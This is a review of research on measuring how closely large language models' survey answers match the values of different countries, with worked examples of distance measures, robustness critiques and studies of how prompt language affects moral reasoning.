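Suppose a survey question has five possible answers, from 1 (never justifiable) to 5 (always justifiable). In one country, 40% of people choose 1, 10% choose 2, 10% choose 4 and 40% choose 5, so the average is 3. Model A answers 3 every time. Model B answers 2 half the time and 4 the other half. Both models match the country's average exactly, even though nobody in the country chose Model A's answer.

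Whether a study picks this up depends on its measure. The simplest is the gap between averages, which is zero for both models. The second is total variation distance, the same half-sum that measured misplaced references in the loan example, now applied to shares of answers. It treats every wrong option as equally wrong. The third, Wasserstein distance, also counts how far the answers would have to move along the scale. If $F_M(k)$ and $F_C(k)$ are the shares of the model's and the country's answers at option $k$ or below, and there are $N$ options, the version that runs from 0 to 1 is

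$$W = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\left|F_M(k)-F_C(k)\right|.$$

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Gap in averages | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 40% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 40% | | | |
| Model A | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Model B | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Wasserstein distance is usually the better choice for ordered answers. As Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) explain in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, a change from "strongly agree" to "agree" should count as smaller than a change to "strongly disagree".

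Studies that use the cultural map work with averages. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the steps. Researchers put the answers to the ten questions on a common scale and run a principal component analysis, a technique that finds the directions along which respondents differ most. They keep two directions, rotate them to make them easier to interpret, and average each country's respondents. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) gives the final rescaling to the published map as $x = 1.81 \cdot PC_1 + 0.38$ and $y = 1.61 \cdot PC_2 - 0.01$. The model's answers go through the same steps, and the distance between model $M$ and country $C$ is the length of a straight line:

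$$d = \sqrt{(x_M-x_C)^2+(y_M-y_C)^2}.$$

Models A and B would land on the same spot.

Other researchers use correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether two sets of answers rise and fall together. If a country's averages on three questions are 2, 3 and 4, and a model's are 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1 even though the model is one point too high on every question. So a model can do well on correlation and badly on distance, and this matters for Japan.

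### The GPT models of 2020 to 2024

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) placed OpenAI's models on the map beside 107 countries and territories. The final version, published in *PNAS Nexus* in September 2024, covers five models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. All five have since been superseded, but later researchers still start from this study, and at least two groups repeated its method in 2026.

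Tao and colleagues told each model, in English, that it was "an average human being" answering a survey. They repeated the ten questions with ten variations on that phrase, such as "typical person" and "world citizen", and averaged the results. They used only one variation for GPT-3, which OpenAI had withdrawn. All five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland and 0.21 from Andorra, but 4.10 from Jordan, 4.00 from Libya and 3.95 from Ghana. All five leaned towards self-expression values to a similar degree. They differed on the other axis, with no trend over time.

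They then tried cultural prompting, which means telling a model to answer as "an average human being born in" a named country and living there. GPT-4o's average distance fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and its distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But its answers moved closer for only 71% of countries. For Taiwan the distance grew from 2.40 to 3.94, and for Finland from 0.20 to 2.43. GPT-4o's answers had already been close to Finland's, so there was little room for improvement, but 2.43 is about as large as its average distance across all countries without cultural prompting. Perhaps GPT-4o exaggerated whatever it associated with Finns.

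### Three studies from 2025

In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) put Hofstede's questions to ten models, five American and five Chinese. They told each model to play an average person from each of 20 countries, in each of 20 languages. The models all date from before 2025 and include GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Qwen 2.5. Whatever the country, the answers clustered near the middle of nearly every dimension, while the real countries' scores were much further apart.

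This clustering makes raw distance misleading. India was the best-matched country by that measure, mainly because its scores are close to the world average, so a model that gives average answers for every country matches India by accident. Sukiennik and colleagues therefore ranked countries by a "deviation ratio", where a higher figure means a better match. The United States scored 1.99, far ahead of Germany (1.13) and Japan (1.03). Bangladesh came last with 0.59, just below Portugal (0.62), Turkey (0.66) and Pakistan (0.67).

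I would not lean hard on that ranking.

The paper's text defines the ratio's numerator as the distance between the model's answers and the world average, but its equation uses the distance between the country's real scores and the world average. Under the equation, a model that misses two countries by the same amount gets a better score for the more unusual one, whatever it answered. Hofstede's formula also includes a constant for each dimension, and the published human scores don't give its value, so Bulté and Rigouts Terryn compare only relative differences. Absolute distances like those of Sukiennik and colleagues depend on the constant. The bunching in the middle is the more reliable result.

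Bulté and Rigouts Terryn combined Hofstede's 24 questions with 39 from the World Values Survey and collected 332,640 replies from ten models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral Large, in late 2024 and April 2025. The study covered 11 countries, each paired with one language, and volunteer native speakers corrected the machine translations. Some prompts asked in the local language for a general human perspective. Others asked, in either the local language or English, for the perspective of a person from a specific country, such as Brazil.

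Naming the culture in the prompt brought the models' answers closer to those of the target country. Across 23 World Values Survey questions, the average correlation with the target country was 0.47 when only the prompt's language pointed to the country, 0.57 when the prompt also named the culture, and 0.55 when the prompt named the culture in English. But the models' answers stayed close to those of Germany, the Netherlands, the United States and Japan almost regardless of which country the researchers asked for. The table gives the results for the English prompts that named a culture.

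| Perspective requested | Correlation with people in that country | Correlation with Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| American | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| German | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Japanese | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Arab (compared with Egypt) | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Russian | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Chinese | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Iranian | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Brazilian | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Turkish | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Indian | 0.20 | 0.72 |

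A model asked to answer as an Indian gave answers much closer to Americans' than to Indians'. Prompts to answer as an Arab changed models' usual answers the most, but the resulting answers matched those of Iranians (0.67) and Turks (0.62) better than those of Egyptians (0.48). They even matched Iranians and Turks better than the answers models gave when asked to be an Iranian or a Turk. These answers look more like those of a generic religious conservative than those of an Egyptian. However, the Egyptian figures are based on fewer questions, because interviewers in Egypt left out four, including those on homosexuality and sex before marriage.

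The question about homosexuality also shows the models' fixed positions most clearly. People's views on whether homosexuality is justifiable varied more between the 11 countries than their views on any other question in the set, but the models rated it as highly justifiable in most settings. They were much better at tracking how the importance of religion differed between countries.

Rystrøm and colleagues asked six models, three from Google's Gemma series and three from OpenAI, to imagine survey replies in Danish, Dutch, English or Portuguese. The prompts named no country, and GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled each reply as for or against. The best correlations with real opinion were only around 0.4. In English, all six models matched Americans better than other native speakers. Five models in Dutch and three in Danish also matched Americans better than native speakers of those languages, but none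 did in Portuguese, where the comparison was with Portugal and Brazil.

### Newer models

By September 2026, naming a country worked much better. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) used the ten map questions to test four models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash) on 40 countries. They asked each model ten times what percentage of a population would choose each answer, and averaged the results. Distances on their map aren't comparable with those on Tao and colleagues' because its scale is smaller, with the average country 0.40 from the centre.

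When the prompt mentioned only "a population of adults", the models' answers were 0.49 to 0.62 from the average country, which is worse than guessing the centre of the map. When the prompt named the country, the distance fell to between 0.15 (Gemini) and 0.24 (Qwen), but every model except Gemini still placed countries too far towards self-expression. Daryani and colleagues collected whole distributions, but the map uses only averages, so a good score doesn't show that a model captures how divided a country is.

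The models' answers were also out of date, on average best matching a survey of the country 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one. For the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction since about 1999, the models reproduced between 45% and 68% of the typical change, and adding the year to the prompt barely helped. Six countries, including India, Indonesia and Zimbabwe, had reversed direction. Across the 24 combinations of four models and six countries, the models reproduced the reversal and at least half of the movement only four times.

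The way a prompt mentions a country also affects how closely a model's answers match that country's. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 World Values Survey questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, for 13 countries and in seven languages. Telling GPT-5.4 that the user came from a country reduced its distance from that country's answers by 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. Role-play, the usual form of cultural prompting, reduced it by 0.031, and asking the model to predict what a person from the country would say reduced it by 0.073, from 0.343 to 0.270. Prediction also worked best for Gemini and Qwen, while Claude did about equally well with all three methods.

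Even a perfect forecaster could not have scored zero on this test, because Wedgwood and colleagues compared a single answer, which has no spread, with a whole population's answers. The ordering is still informative because it separates predicting a population's opinions from impersonating one of its members, which cultural prompting mixes together. GPT-5.4 apparently predicts Jordanian opinion better than it impersonates a Jordanian, and it hardly adjusts for a Jordanian user, which is the situation closest to ordinary use.

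### Which regions fare worst

The studies disagree about which countries the models match best, and Japan is the clearest case. It is one of the best-matched countries for Bulté and Rigouts Terryn and for Sukiennik and colleagues, but one of the five worst for Daryani and colleagues, along with Thailand, Taiwan and South Korea. The studies used different models, measures and questions. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found that Japanese respondents' answers rise and fall much as German ones do, so a model whose answers follow the German pattern will correlate well with Japan but can still put Japan in the wrong place on the map. Before calculating their correlations, they also dropped the items on what children should learn, four of which are used in the map. China falls in the middle in the 2025 studies, ranking eighth of 20 countries for Sukiennik and colleagues.

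Models match the values of Muslim-majority countries poorly in most of the comparisons, especially when the prompt names no country. In the distances Tao and colleagues list for GPT-3.5 Turbo and later GPT models, Jordan and Libya were among the countries furthest from every model except GPT-4, for which the furthest were Jordan, Moldova and Tunisia. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe a 64-country study by Liu, Kaneko and Chu in which the four worst results were for Egypt, Libya, Bangladesh and Myanmar. But the models tested by Daryani and colleagues placed Iran most accurately of all 40 countries, with an average error of 0.09. Wedgwood and colleagues' prediction prompts also improved results for Jordan and Egypt more than for most countries. Countries that start far away have more room to improve, but Iran's error is small in absolute terms. For Muslim-majority countries, a model's default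 answers now seem a bigger problem than the answers it gives when asked about a particular country.

The Latin American results are better but uneven. Chile was among the three best-matched countries in the 64-country study, and GPT-4o's default answers were a distance of about 1.57 from Uruguay on Tao and colleagues' map, well below its average of 2.42. Rystrøm and colleagues found no bias toward American values in Portuguese. But Brazil does poorly in the table above, and Sukiennik and colleagues included no Latin American country.

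There is very little evidence for sub-Saharan Africa, and the few countries studied can't represent the whole region. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn included no country from the region, Sukiennik and colleagues included Tanzania (sixteenth of 20), Wedgwood and colleagues Kenya, and Daryani and colleagues Nigeria and Zimbabwe. Ghana's great distance from GPT-4o suggests a problem with default answers, and Kenya's large gains suggest that newer models can partly correct for it when asked.

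### Populations and traditions

Within these limits, questionnaires are a reasonable way to compare models with populations. They can show whose average opinions a model's default answers resemble, and whether naming a country moves the answers in the right direction. They are a weaker guide to what a model will do in conversation, as Tao and colleagues warn, and the answers can shift with the wording or order of the options.

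A country is also a crude unit of comparison. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) describes a comparison that uses individual respondents to the European Social Survey, which covers 29 European countries and Israel and records people's demographic details. This lets researchers test whether a model resembles, for example, the young or the well educated more than it resembles any nation. Czolgowski and Iyasele similarly divide three countries into 63 groups by sex, age and education, but they cite work by Hu and Collier in which such characteristics explained less than 10% of the variation in people's judgments on most subjective tasks.

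Going from populations to intellectual traditions is a much bigger step, though the labels on the cultural map make it look small. The "African-Islamic" group of countries includes both Jordan and Ghana, where most people are Christian, so a model's distance from that group can't be treated as a finding about either African or Islamic thought. The "Confucian" group covers people in places such as Japan and South Korea, most of whom may never have read the *Analects*. According to Daryani and colleagues, both countries reversed direction on the map within about two decades, although the *Analects* stayed the same.

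The questions also leave out people's reasons, where much of the difference between traditions lies. A Confucian, a Catholic and a retired army officer may all want more respect for authority for different reasons, but the survey records the same answer from each.

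## Experiments on whether questionnaire results can be trusted

Comparing a model's survey answers with a country's makes sense only if the answers depend on what the question asks and not on how the researcher presents it. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested this assumption, which they call stability, and two others that questionnaire studies rely on. Stability means that a model's cultural alignment stays much the same when the presentation of a question changes but its meaning doesn't. The second assumption, extrapolability, is that a model which matches a culture on a few issues will generally match it on others. The third, steerability, is that a prompt can reliably make a model answer as people from a particular culture would.

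They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, all of which newer models have since replaced. They asked each model every question three times, usually with the temperature (the setting that controls how random the word choice is) at zero.

### Changing the layout

Khan and colleagues took 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, each with four ordered answers and complete data for 15 countries, including Brazil, Jordan, Nigeria, Pakistan and Japan. They varied the order of the answers, so that a question about how important religion is in the respondent's life listed "very important" first in some prompts and last in others. They also varied whether prompts asked for the number of the chosen answer or its full text.

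Every model's answers shifted, often by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Neighbouring answers on a four-point question are a third of the scale apart, so a model that moves one step on about every third question has an average shift of 0.114. Such a model is not close to answering at random, but the shift is enough to change which country it seems to resemble.

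A second experiment avoided direct questions about values by having the models rate cover letters for technology jobs. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each letter in two opposite tones, such as individualist and collectivist, to make 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. The models rated the letters singly or in pairs, on scales of four, five or six points, with or without giving reasons, and in the role of a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach.

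Asking for reasons had the largest effects, at 0.770 for long-term versus short-term orientation and 0.487 for indulgence versus restraint, but its effect on power distance was only 0.015. The length of the scale mattered much less, with no effect above 0.088.

Some of these figures are hard to interpret. The prompt for the hiring manager mentions an organisation "focused on improvement and progress", and the prompts for the other roles don't, so it is not surprising that the role made the most difference to long-term orientation (0.367). The printed formula for two-way comparisons multiplies each condition's average by its share of the sample before subtracting. If both conditions averaged 0.6 but made up 70% and 30% of the sample, the formula would give an effect of 0.24 where there was none. Khan and colleagues guarded against false positives by shuffling the ratings between conditions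 10,000 times to see what chance alone would produce. That may be why an effect of 0.298 was not significant while one of 0.076 was.

### Extrapolating and steering

To test extrapolability, Khan and colleagues divided 65 countries equally among the five models and had each model answer Hofstede's 24 questions as a person from each of its countries. They grouped countries with similar scores, first using all six dimensions and then using every smaller set of dimensions. Groupings based on a few dimensions agreed with the full grouping little better than chance. With most of the dimensions, the agreement index rose above 0.8, where 1 means identical groups.

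The same thing happened with Hofstede's human data. This is a good reason not to conclude from individualism alone that a model has Western values, but it doesn't show that models are less coherent than people. Some of the rise is automatic, because a grouping based on five of the six dimensions shares most of its data with the grouping based on all six. Each model also answered for a different set of countries, so differences between models could have been mistaken for differences between cultures.

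To test steerability, the researchers reused the 180 opinion questions. They told each model to imagine being a person from a named country and to convince readers that its choices were typical of that country. The models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from human answers as the countries' answers were from one another. A prompt that the optimisation program DSPy built from examples of human answers reduced this ratio to 1.94. The lowest ratios for any single model were 5.66 with the original prompt and 1.38 with the optimised one. These ratios suggest that answers from people in another country would usually be closer to Jordanian opinion, for example, than answers from a model told to imagine being Jordanian.

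Like Wedgwood and colleagues' test, this comparison puts the models at a disadvantage. It compares something like one person's answers with what appear to be national averages. Suppose 40% of a country's people choose the first of four options, 30% the second, 20% the third and 10% the fourth. The average and standard deviation are both 0.33, so a randomly chosen citizen's answer would typically differ from the country's average by about three times 0.114. A ratio of 1.94 is therefore weak evidence that the models answered unlike people.

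The figure of 6.14 is harder to explain. If countries differ by about 0.114 on each question, the models' answers must have been about 0.70 away from the countries' answers, whereas random answers would be only about 0.37 away from those of a country in the middle of the scale. Something other than poor role-play, such as the coding of the answers, may have contributed. Daryani and colleagues avoided the mismatch by asking for percentages, and they got much better results from naming a country.

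### Valuing lives by nationality

Khan and colleagues also re-examined a more alarming result. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed models two outcomes at a time, asked which they would prefer, and told them to reply with only "A" or "B". From many such choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, a number for how strongly the model favoured it. For $N$ lives in country $X$, they fitted the curve

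$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

and looked for the numbers of lives in two countries that had equal utility. They reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and described such results as evidence of "deeply ingrained biases".

Khan and colleagues suspected that the lack of a neutral answer was responsible. They asked GPT-4o to rate its preference between saving a person from one country and saving a person from another, using every pairing of the same 11 countries in both orders. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but on a five-point scale it chose "no preference" for every pair, and all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50.

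Mazeika and colleagues partly answer this objection. They note that GPT-4o may deny any such preference when asked outright, so they would not be surprised if it chose a neutral option. They also argue that a model can express indifference under forced choice by picking the same letter every time. For example, GPT-4o picked "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, whichever was listed first, but consistently took the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into an even split, so a model that was indifferent in this way would give every country the same score. They also found similar utilities when they changed the language, punctuation, wording or option labels.

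This is a good reply to the charge that forced choice creates a ranking out of nothing. But none of those variations let the model decline to choose, and a consistent lean can still be a very slight one. The exchange rate can also make a small lean look enormous. If two countries' curves have the same slope $a$, the number of lives in $X$ that equals one life in $Y$ is

$$\frac{N_X}{N_Y} = e^{(b_Y-b_X)/a}.$$

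When the gap between $b_Y$ and $b_X$ is 0.5, a slope of 0.5 gives a rate of 2.7 to one, and a slope of 0.2 gives a rate of 12.2 to one. A model whose choices depend only weakly on the number of lives will therefore produce extreme rates between countries, even if it barely distinguishes between them.

Like Mazeika and colleagues, Khan and colleagues also found a ranking of nationalities, but they didn't estimate exchange rates, so they didn't reproduce the ten-to-one figure. The two results are compatible. GPT-4o's choices favoured some nationalities when it had to choose between them, but it treated them equally when that was an option. This preference might matter in a product that has to rank people, but a researcher would need to test that product to find out.

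The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* (2026) applies forced choice to the newer models Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3, asking, for example, which of two countries the model trusts more to be a force for good. The researchers ask about each pair in both orders and request a brief reason, but they offer no neutral answer and leave refusals out of the scores. The country rankings therefore don't measure how often these models would have declined to choose.

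### Sampling the answers

Even with a fixed layout, researchers must decide how to get an answer from the model. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compared greedy decoding with sampling. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so it gives the same answer each time. Sampling, which most chatbots use, chooses tokens partly at random, so answers can vary between runs. The study also compared prompts that asked for only a number with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning first. It used 143 World Values Survey questions in English, German and Czech, and tested four small open models (7 to 9 billion parameters), none of them recent.

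The choice of decoding method could determine whether a model appeared to answer much like a Westerner or unlike people from any country. When Libovický had a Mistral model reason first and sampled its answers, its average squared difference from Americans was 0.022, about as small as the differences between Western countries (0.009 to 0.024). With the same reasoning prompt and greedy decoding, the difference was 0.188, compared with 0.069 between Germany and Iran, the two most dissimilar countries in the comparison.

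Libovický recommends at least 100 samples for stable averages, and comparing whole distributions may require several hundred. Most earlier studies used between one and ten. Libovický lists Tao et al. and Sukiennik et al. as using greedy decoding, and Bulté and Rigouts Terryn as taking six samples.

A model can also match a population's average answers without matching how those answers correlate. For example, people who want religion to play a stronger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický calculated the correlation between answers to each pair of questions, first across human respondents and then across repeated runs of a model, and measured the distance between the two sets of correlations. Human populations were between 0.64 and 0.95 apart from one another on this measure, while the models were roughly 1.1 to 2.1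 away from the human populations. The Mistral setup that matched the averages very well scored 1.62. Its answers were too consistent with one another, as if every respondent held a simple ideology.

Part of that tidiness may come from the procedure. Libovický gave the model the whole questionnaire in one conversation, so earlier answers could influence later ones. Larger models might also do better. But the measure is relevant to intellectual traditions because they connect their views on religion, family and government. A model could match a population's average on all three subjects and still get the connections wrong.

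### Changing a fact that matters

A good answer should change when a relevant detail changes, but not when an irrelevant one does. *MCEval* (Huang, Yang and Zhang, 2025) is a benchmark that tests both. It covers knowledge of customs and recognition of stereotypes rather than survey opinions, but researchers could use the same design for values.

Huang and colleagues had language models write, rephrase, translate and check questions, and ended up with 39,897 on customs and 17,940 on stereotypes. The questions cover 13 cultures, nine of which the researchers identify by a European language and none of which is African. In one example, a Japanese guest at a birthday party in China gives the host a clock, and the model has to judge whether this respects the host's traditions. The correct answer is "no", because a clock is an unlucky gift in China. In the counterfactual version, the guest gives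 tea, so the answer becomes "yes". In what Huang and colleagues call the confounder version, an American gives the clock, and the answer is still "no".

They tested Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3, both from December 2024. The table gives average accuracy on the English questions about customs.

| | Original | Irrelevant detail changed | Relevant fact changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 84.4% | 81.7% | 57.1% |
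| DeepSeek-V3 | 87.2% | 84.8% | 50.0% |

Huang and colleagues attribute the drop largely to data leakage, meaning that the original material was in the models' training data. A simpler possible explanation is that the models tend to answer "no". In the examples the paper prints, the correct answer is "no" to the original and confounder questions and "yes" to the counterfactual one. On such questions, a model that always answered "no" would score 100% on the original and confounder versions and 0% on the counterfactual, and a weaker tendency to answer "no" would produce a pattern like the one in the table. DeepSeek-V3 answered "no" to all three English versions of a question about giving chrysanthemums, a flower of mourning in China, and so got two of them right.

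Researchers could tell these explanations apart by including equal numbers of questions whose initial answer is "yes" and questions whose initial answer is "no". With that correction, the method would be useful for testing reasoning within a tradition. In al-Ghazali's example of the sinking ship, a researcher could change the cargo, which should not affect the ruling, and then make the danger threaten the whole community, which might affect it.

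### Stability in newer models

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether models' answers have become more stable. The researchers tested two Llama models from 2024, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five. They varied the task rather than the layout. The models compared 15 countries in pairs while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no task at all. Four of the six comparisons were matters of taste, such as which country has the more interesting culture. The other two, which country is more democratic and which has the higher life expectancy, were more factual.

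For each model and each comparison, Trhlik and colleagues tested whether the model's choices differed significantly between each pair of tasks. They found a statistically significant difference in 37% of the 300 cases. The smallest Llama model was the most consistent, with 15 differences out of a possible 60, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least consistent, with 33, of which 14 were on the two factual comparisons. Because each model answered 126,000 prompts, even small differences can be statistically significant. On the factual comparisons, the average gap in rank between richer and poorer countries changed by only 0.4 places.

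On matters of taste, that gap moved by 1.9 places. Relative to its own average, each of the five models ranked Global South countries higher when writing a video script and Global North countries higher when it had no task. Questionnaire studies normally ask a bare question, with no task, so they may be measuring models when they most favour rich countries. Three of the five models, including Claude, leaned towards the Global South overall on matters of taste.

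Trhlik and colleagues also estimated utilities for 50 outcomes. The broad ranking of different kinds of outcome stayed the same when the task changed, but exchange rates, including those between lives in different regions, changed by a median factor of 2.47. Paraphrasing the question or raising the temperature had far smaller effects.

Some of this variation may be reasonable. A person might also praise different countries in a school essay and in a chatty video, and a more capable model could be better at recognizing what each genre calls for. Even reasonable variation would be a problem for anyone who wants to give a model one score for cultural alignment. Models are also still sensitive to the order of options. For their main test, Trhlik and colleagues kept only choices that stayed the same when the two countries swapped places, which excluded about a fifth of the trials.

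### Checks for a credible study

Khan and colleagues say that their three assumptions fail in general but may hold in particular circumstances, and that their own experiments are limited too. They don't conclude that questionnaires are worthless, which seems right, but each study has to show that its own result is robust.

The basic check is to ask every question in several formats and see whether the conclusion survives. The distances in this example are invented:

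| Format | Distance from Denmark | Distance from Jordan | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual order, answer by number | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Reversed order, answer by number | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Usual order, answer in words | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Reversed order, answer in words | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.06 |

The distance from Denmark varies by 0.11 across the formats, so publishing any one of the four figures as the model's alignment with Danes would be a mistake. A researcher could reasonably report that the model is closer to Denmark than to Jordan, because this is true in every format, but not if the sign in the last column changed between formats.

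The formats should include both a forced choice and a version with a neutral option, because always choosing "no preference" may be a habit from post-training. The researcher should report how often the model chooses the neutral option. Answers should come from at least about 100 samples, and from at least one realistic task as well as bare questions. To claim alignment with a culture as a whole, a researcher should also test issues that played no part in the original finding, and check whether the model's opinions correlate with one another as people's do.

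A researcher could try twenty question formats and publish only the most striking result. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend preregistration, which means publishing the questions, formats and analysis before collecting any answers. They also suggest red-teaming, in which someone tries to overturn the result with small changes to the method, as they did with the neutral option.

None of the large studies of national values described earlier fully meets this standard, although Tao and colleagues did average over ten descriptions of the respondent. The largest differences these studies found are the most likely to remain under stricter testing. Answers would have to be very unstable to erase the gap that Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found when they asked for an Indian perspective and got largely American answers. But reversing the order of the options could easily swap Turkey and Pakistan,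 which are almost level in Sukiennik and colleagues' ranking.

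## Effects of prompt language, developer's country and training

Cultural bias in a model's answers could come from the language of the question, the developer's country, the training data, or the developer's choices in post-training. In ordinary comparisons, these factors change together. For example, comparing a Chinese chatbot answering in Chinese with an American one answering in English changes all four, so any of them could explain a difference. Studies that change one factor and hold the others constant are more informative, though few manage this completely.

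### Arabic prompts and Western drinks

A prompt in Arabic does not always get an answer that fits Arab culture. *Having Beer After Prayer?* (Naous, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) tested models with CAMeL, a benchmark that contrasts Arab and Western names, foods, drinks and other items in Arabic sentences. In one example, the model has to complete a sentence in which the speaker is going out with friends after the Maghrib (sunset) prayer to drink something. Coffee or hibiscus tea would fit, but wine hardly would, since Islamic law forbids alcohol. The suggestions from GPT-4 and Jais, a model built in the United Arab Emirates, included wine, whisky and tequila.

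Naous and colleagues found that the models they tested, all from before 2025, favoured Western items over Arab ones, including those trained only on Arabic. English text in the training data therefore can't fully explain the preference. They also examined six collections of Arabic training text and concluded that common sources such as Wikipedia may be poorly suited to training culturally aware models if developers use them unadjusted. Arabic text can be about Western subjects, as in an Arabic encyclopedia article about a Hollywood actor.

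In a follow-up, *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, Naous and Xu (2025) tested models on 367 matching Arabic and English contexts, filled with 58,086 Arab and Western names and items. The models' performance differed less between the two cultures in English than in Arabic.

Some of what looks like a preference for the West is a failure to recognise Arab names. Many Arabic names are also everyday words (Karim means "generous"), and Arabic has no capital letters to mark the difference. In Arabic, the models struggled with items that were very frequent in the training text and could have several senses, and with items whose spelling overlaps with words in other languages that use the Arabic script. Naous and Xu attribute this to the way models divide text into tokens. Frequent strings tend to get a single token, which then has to represent every sense of the word, and larger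 Arabic vocabularies made the problem worse. Adding more Arabic text therefore wouldn't necessarily fix it.

### Moral reasoning in six languages

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the language of a moral dilemma changes how a model reasons about it. They gave dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish to 13 open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. English speakers had judged some of the dilemmas, and Chinese annotators had judged others. For one set, UniMoral, researchers had collected judgments separately from speakers of each language.

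UniMoral is the fairest of these comparisons because it scores the Hindi answers against Hindi speakers and the Arabic answers against Arabic speakers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The Hindi score should have been much higher if prompting in Hindi made the models reflect Hindi speakers' morality. On the dilemmas from China, the models scored highest in Russian (0.51) and slightly lower in English, Chinese and Spanish.

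The reasons the models gave varied less than their verdicts. Farid and colleagues had an LLM judge score each explanation from one model, Qwen3.5-27B, against ten ethical frameworks. Utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effect on overall welfare, came first in five languages, with 38% to 56% of the total. Hindi was the exception, with deontology first at 38%. Explanations in Chinese were spread across the frameworks and showed no clear emphasis on harmony or the collective. Divine command theory, which holds that an act is right because God commands it, never got more than 3%, even in Arabic.

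The Arabic result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a Muslim jurist who argues from *maslaha* talks about public benefit and harm, which the judge could easily classify as utilitarian. Very little Islamic legal reasoning consists only of saying that God commands something. One expert checked the judge's scores on 40 explanations and found them close, but these were all in English or Hindi. The utilitarian finding is also in tension with Samway and colleagues' results, in which models appealed mostly to duties when they reasoned before choosing. The two studies used different dilemmas, models and lists of frameworks, so it is too strong to say that models are utilitarian. Farid and colleagues' narrower finding, that one model reasoned in much the same way in most of the six languages, is better supported.

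They also tried to trace the source of the reasoning by searching training data for passages that matched more than 26,000 responses. Only about 3% of the wording overlapped exactly. The matching passages came from different kinds of sources in each language, so the models produced fairly similar reasoning from different text.

A study in *Nature Human Behaviour* found a clearer effect of prompting in Chinese. According to *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026), researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management found that models gave answers more focused on relationships and context in Chinese, and more individualistic and analytical ones in English. This need not contradict Farid and colleagues, because a model can pay more attention to relationships when it describes a situation and still settle a dilemma by weighing consequences. But the study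 does rule out the claim that prompting in Chinese makes no cultural difference.

### The language of the question and the language of reasoning

A model given a dilemma in Chinese usually reasons in Chinese too, so a change in its verdict could come from the language of the story or the language of the reasoning. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) separated the two effects in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* by also testing mixed cases, such as an English story with reasoning in Chinese.

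Here is how the calculation works, with invented figures for how often a model condemns the person telling the story:

| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Story in English | 42% | 35% |
| Story in Chinese | 39% | 31% |

Let $Y(s,r)$ be the figure for story language $s$ and reasoning language $r$, with $E$ for English and $C$ for Chinese. The effect of the story's language is the average change down the columns,

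$$\Delta_{\text{story}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|Y(C,E)-Y(E,E)| + |Y(C,C)-Y(E,C)|\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}(3+4) = 3.5,$$

and the effect of the reasoning language is the average change along the rows, $\tfrac{1}{2}(7+8) = 7.5$ percentage points.

The actual figures were 3.5 points for the language of the story and 7.2 for the language of the reasoning. They come from nine models that could complete all four combinations, including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4. This part excludes Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, which did not reason in Chinese even when told to. The stories were 847 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese benchmark.

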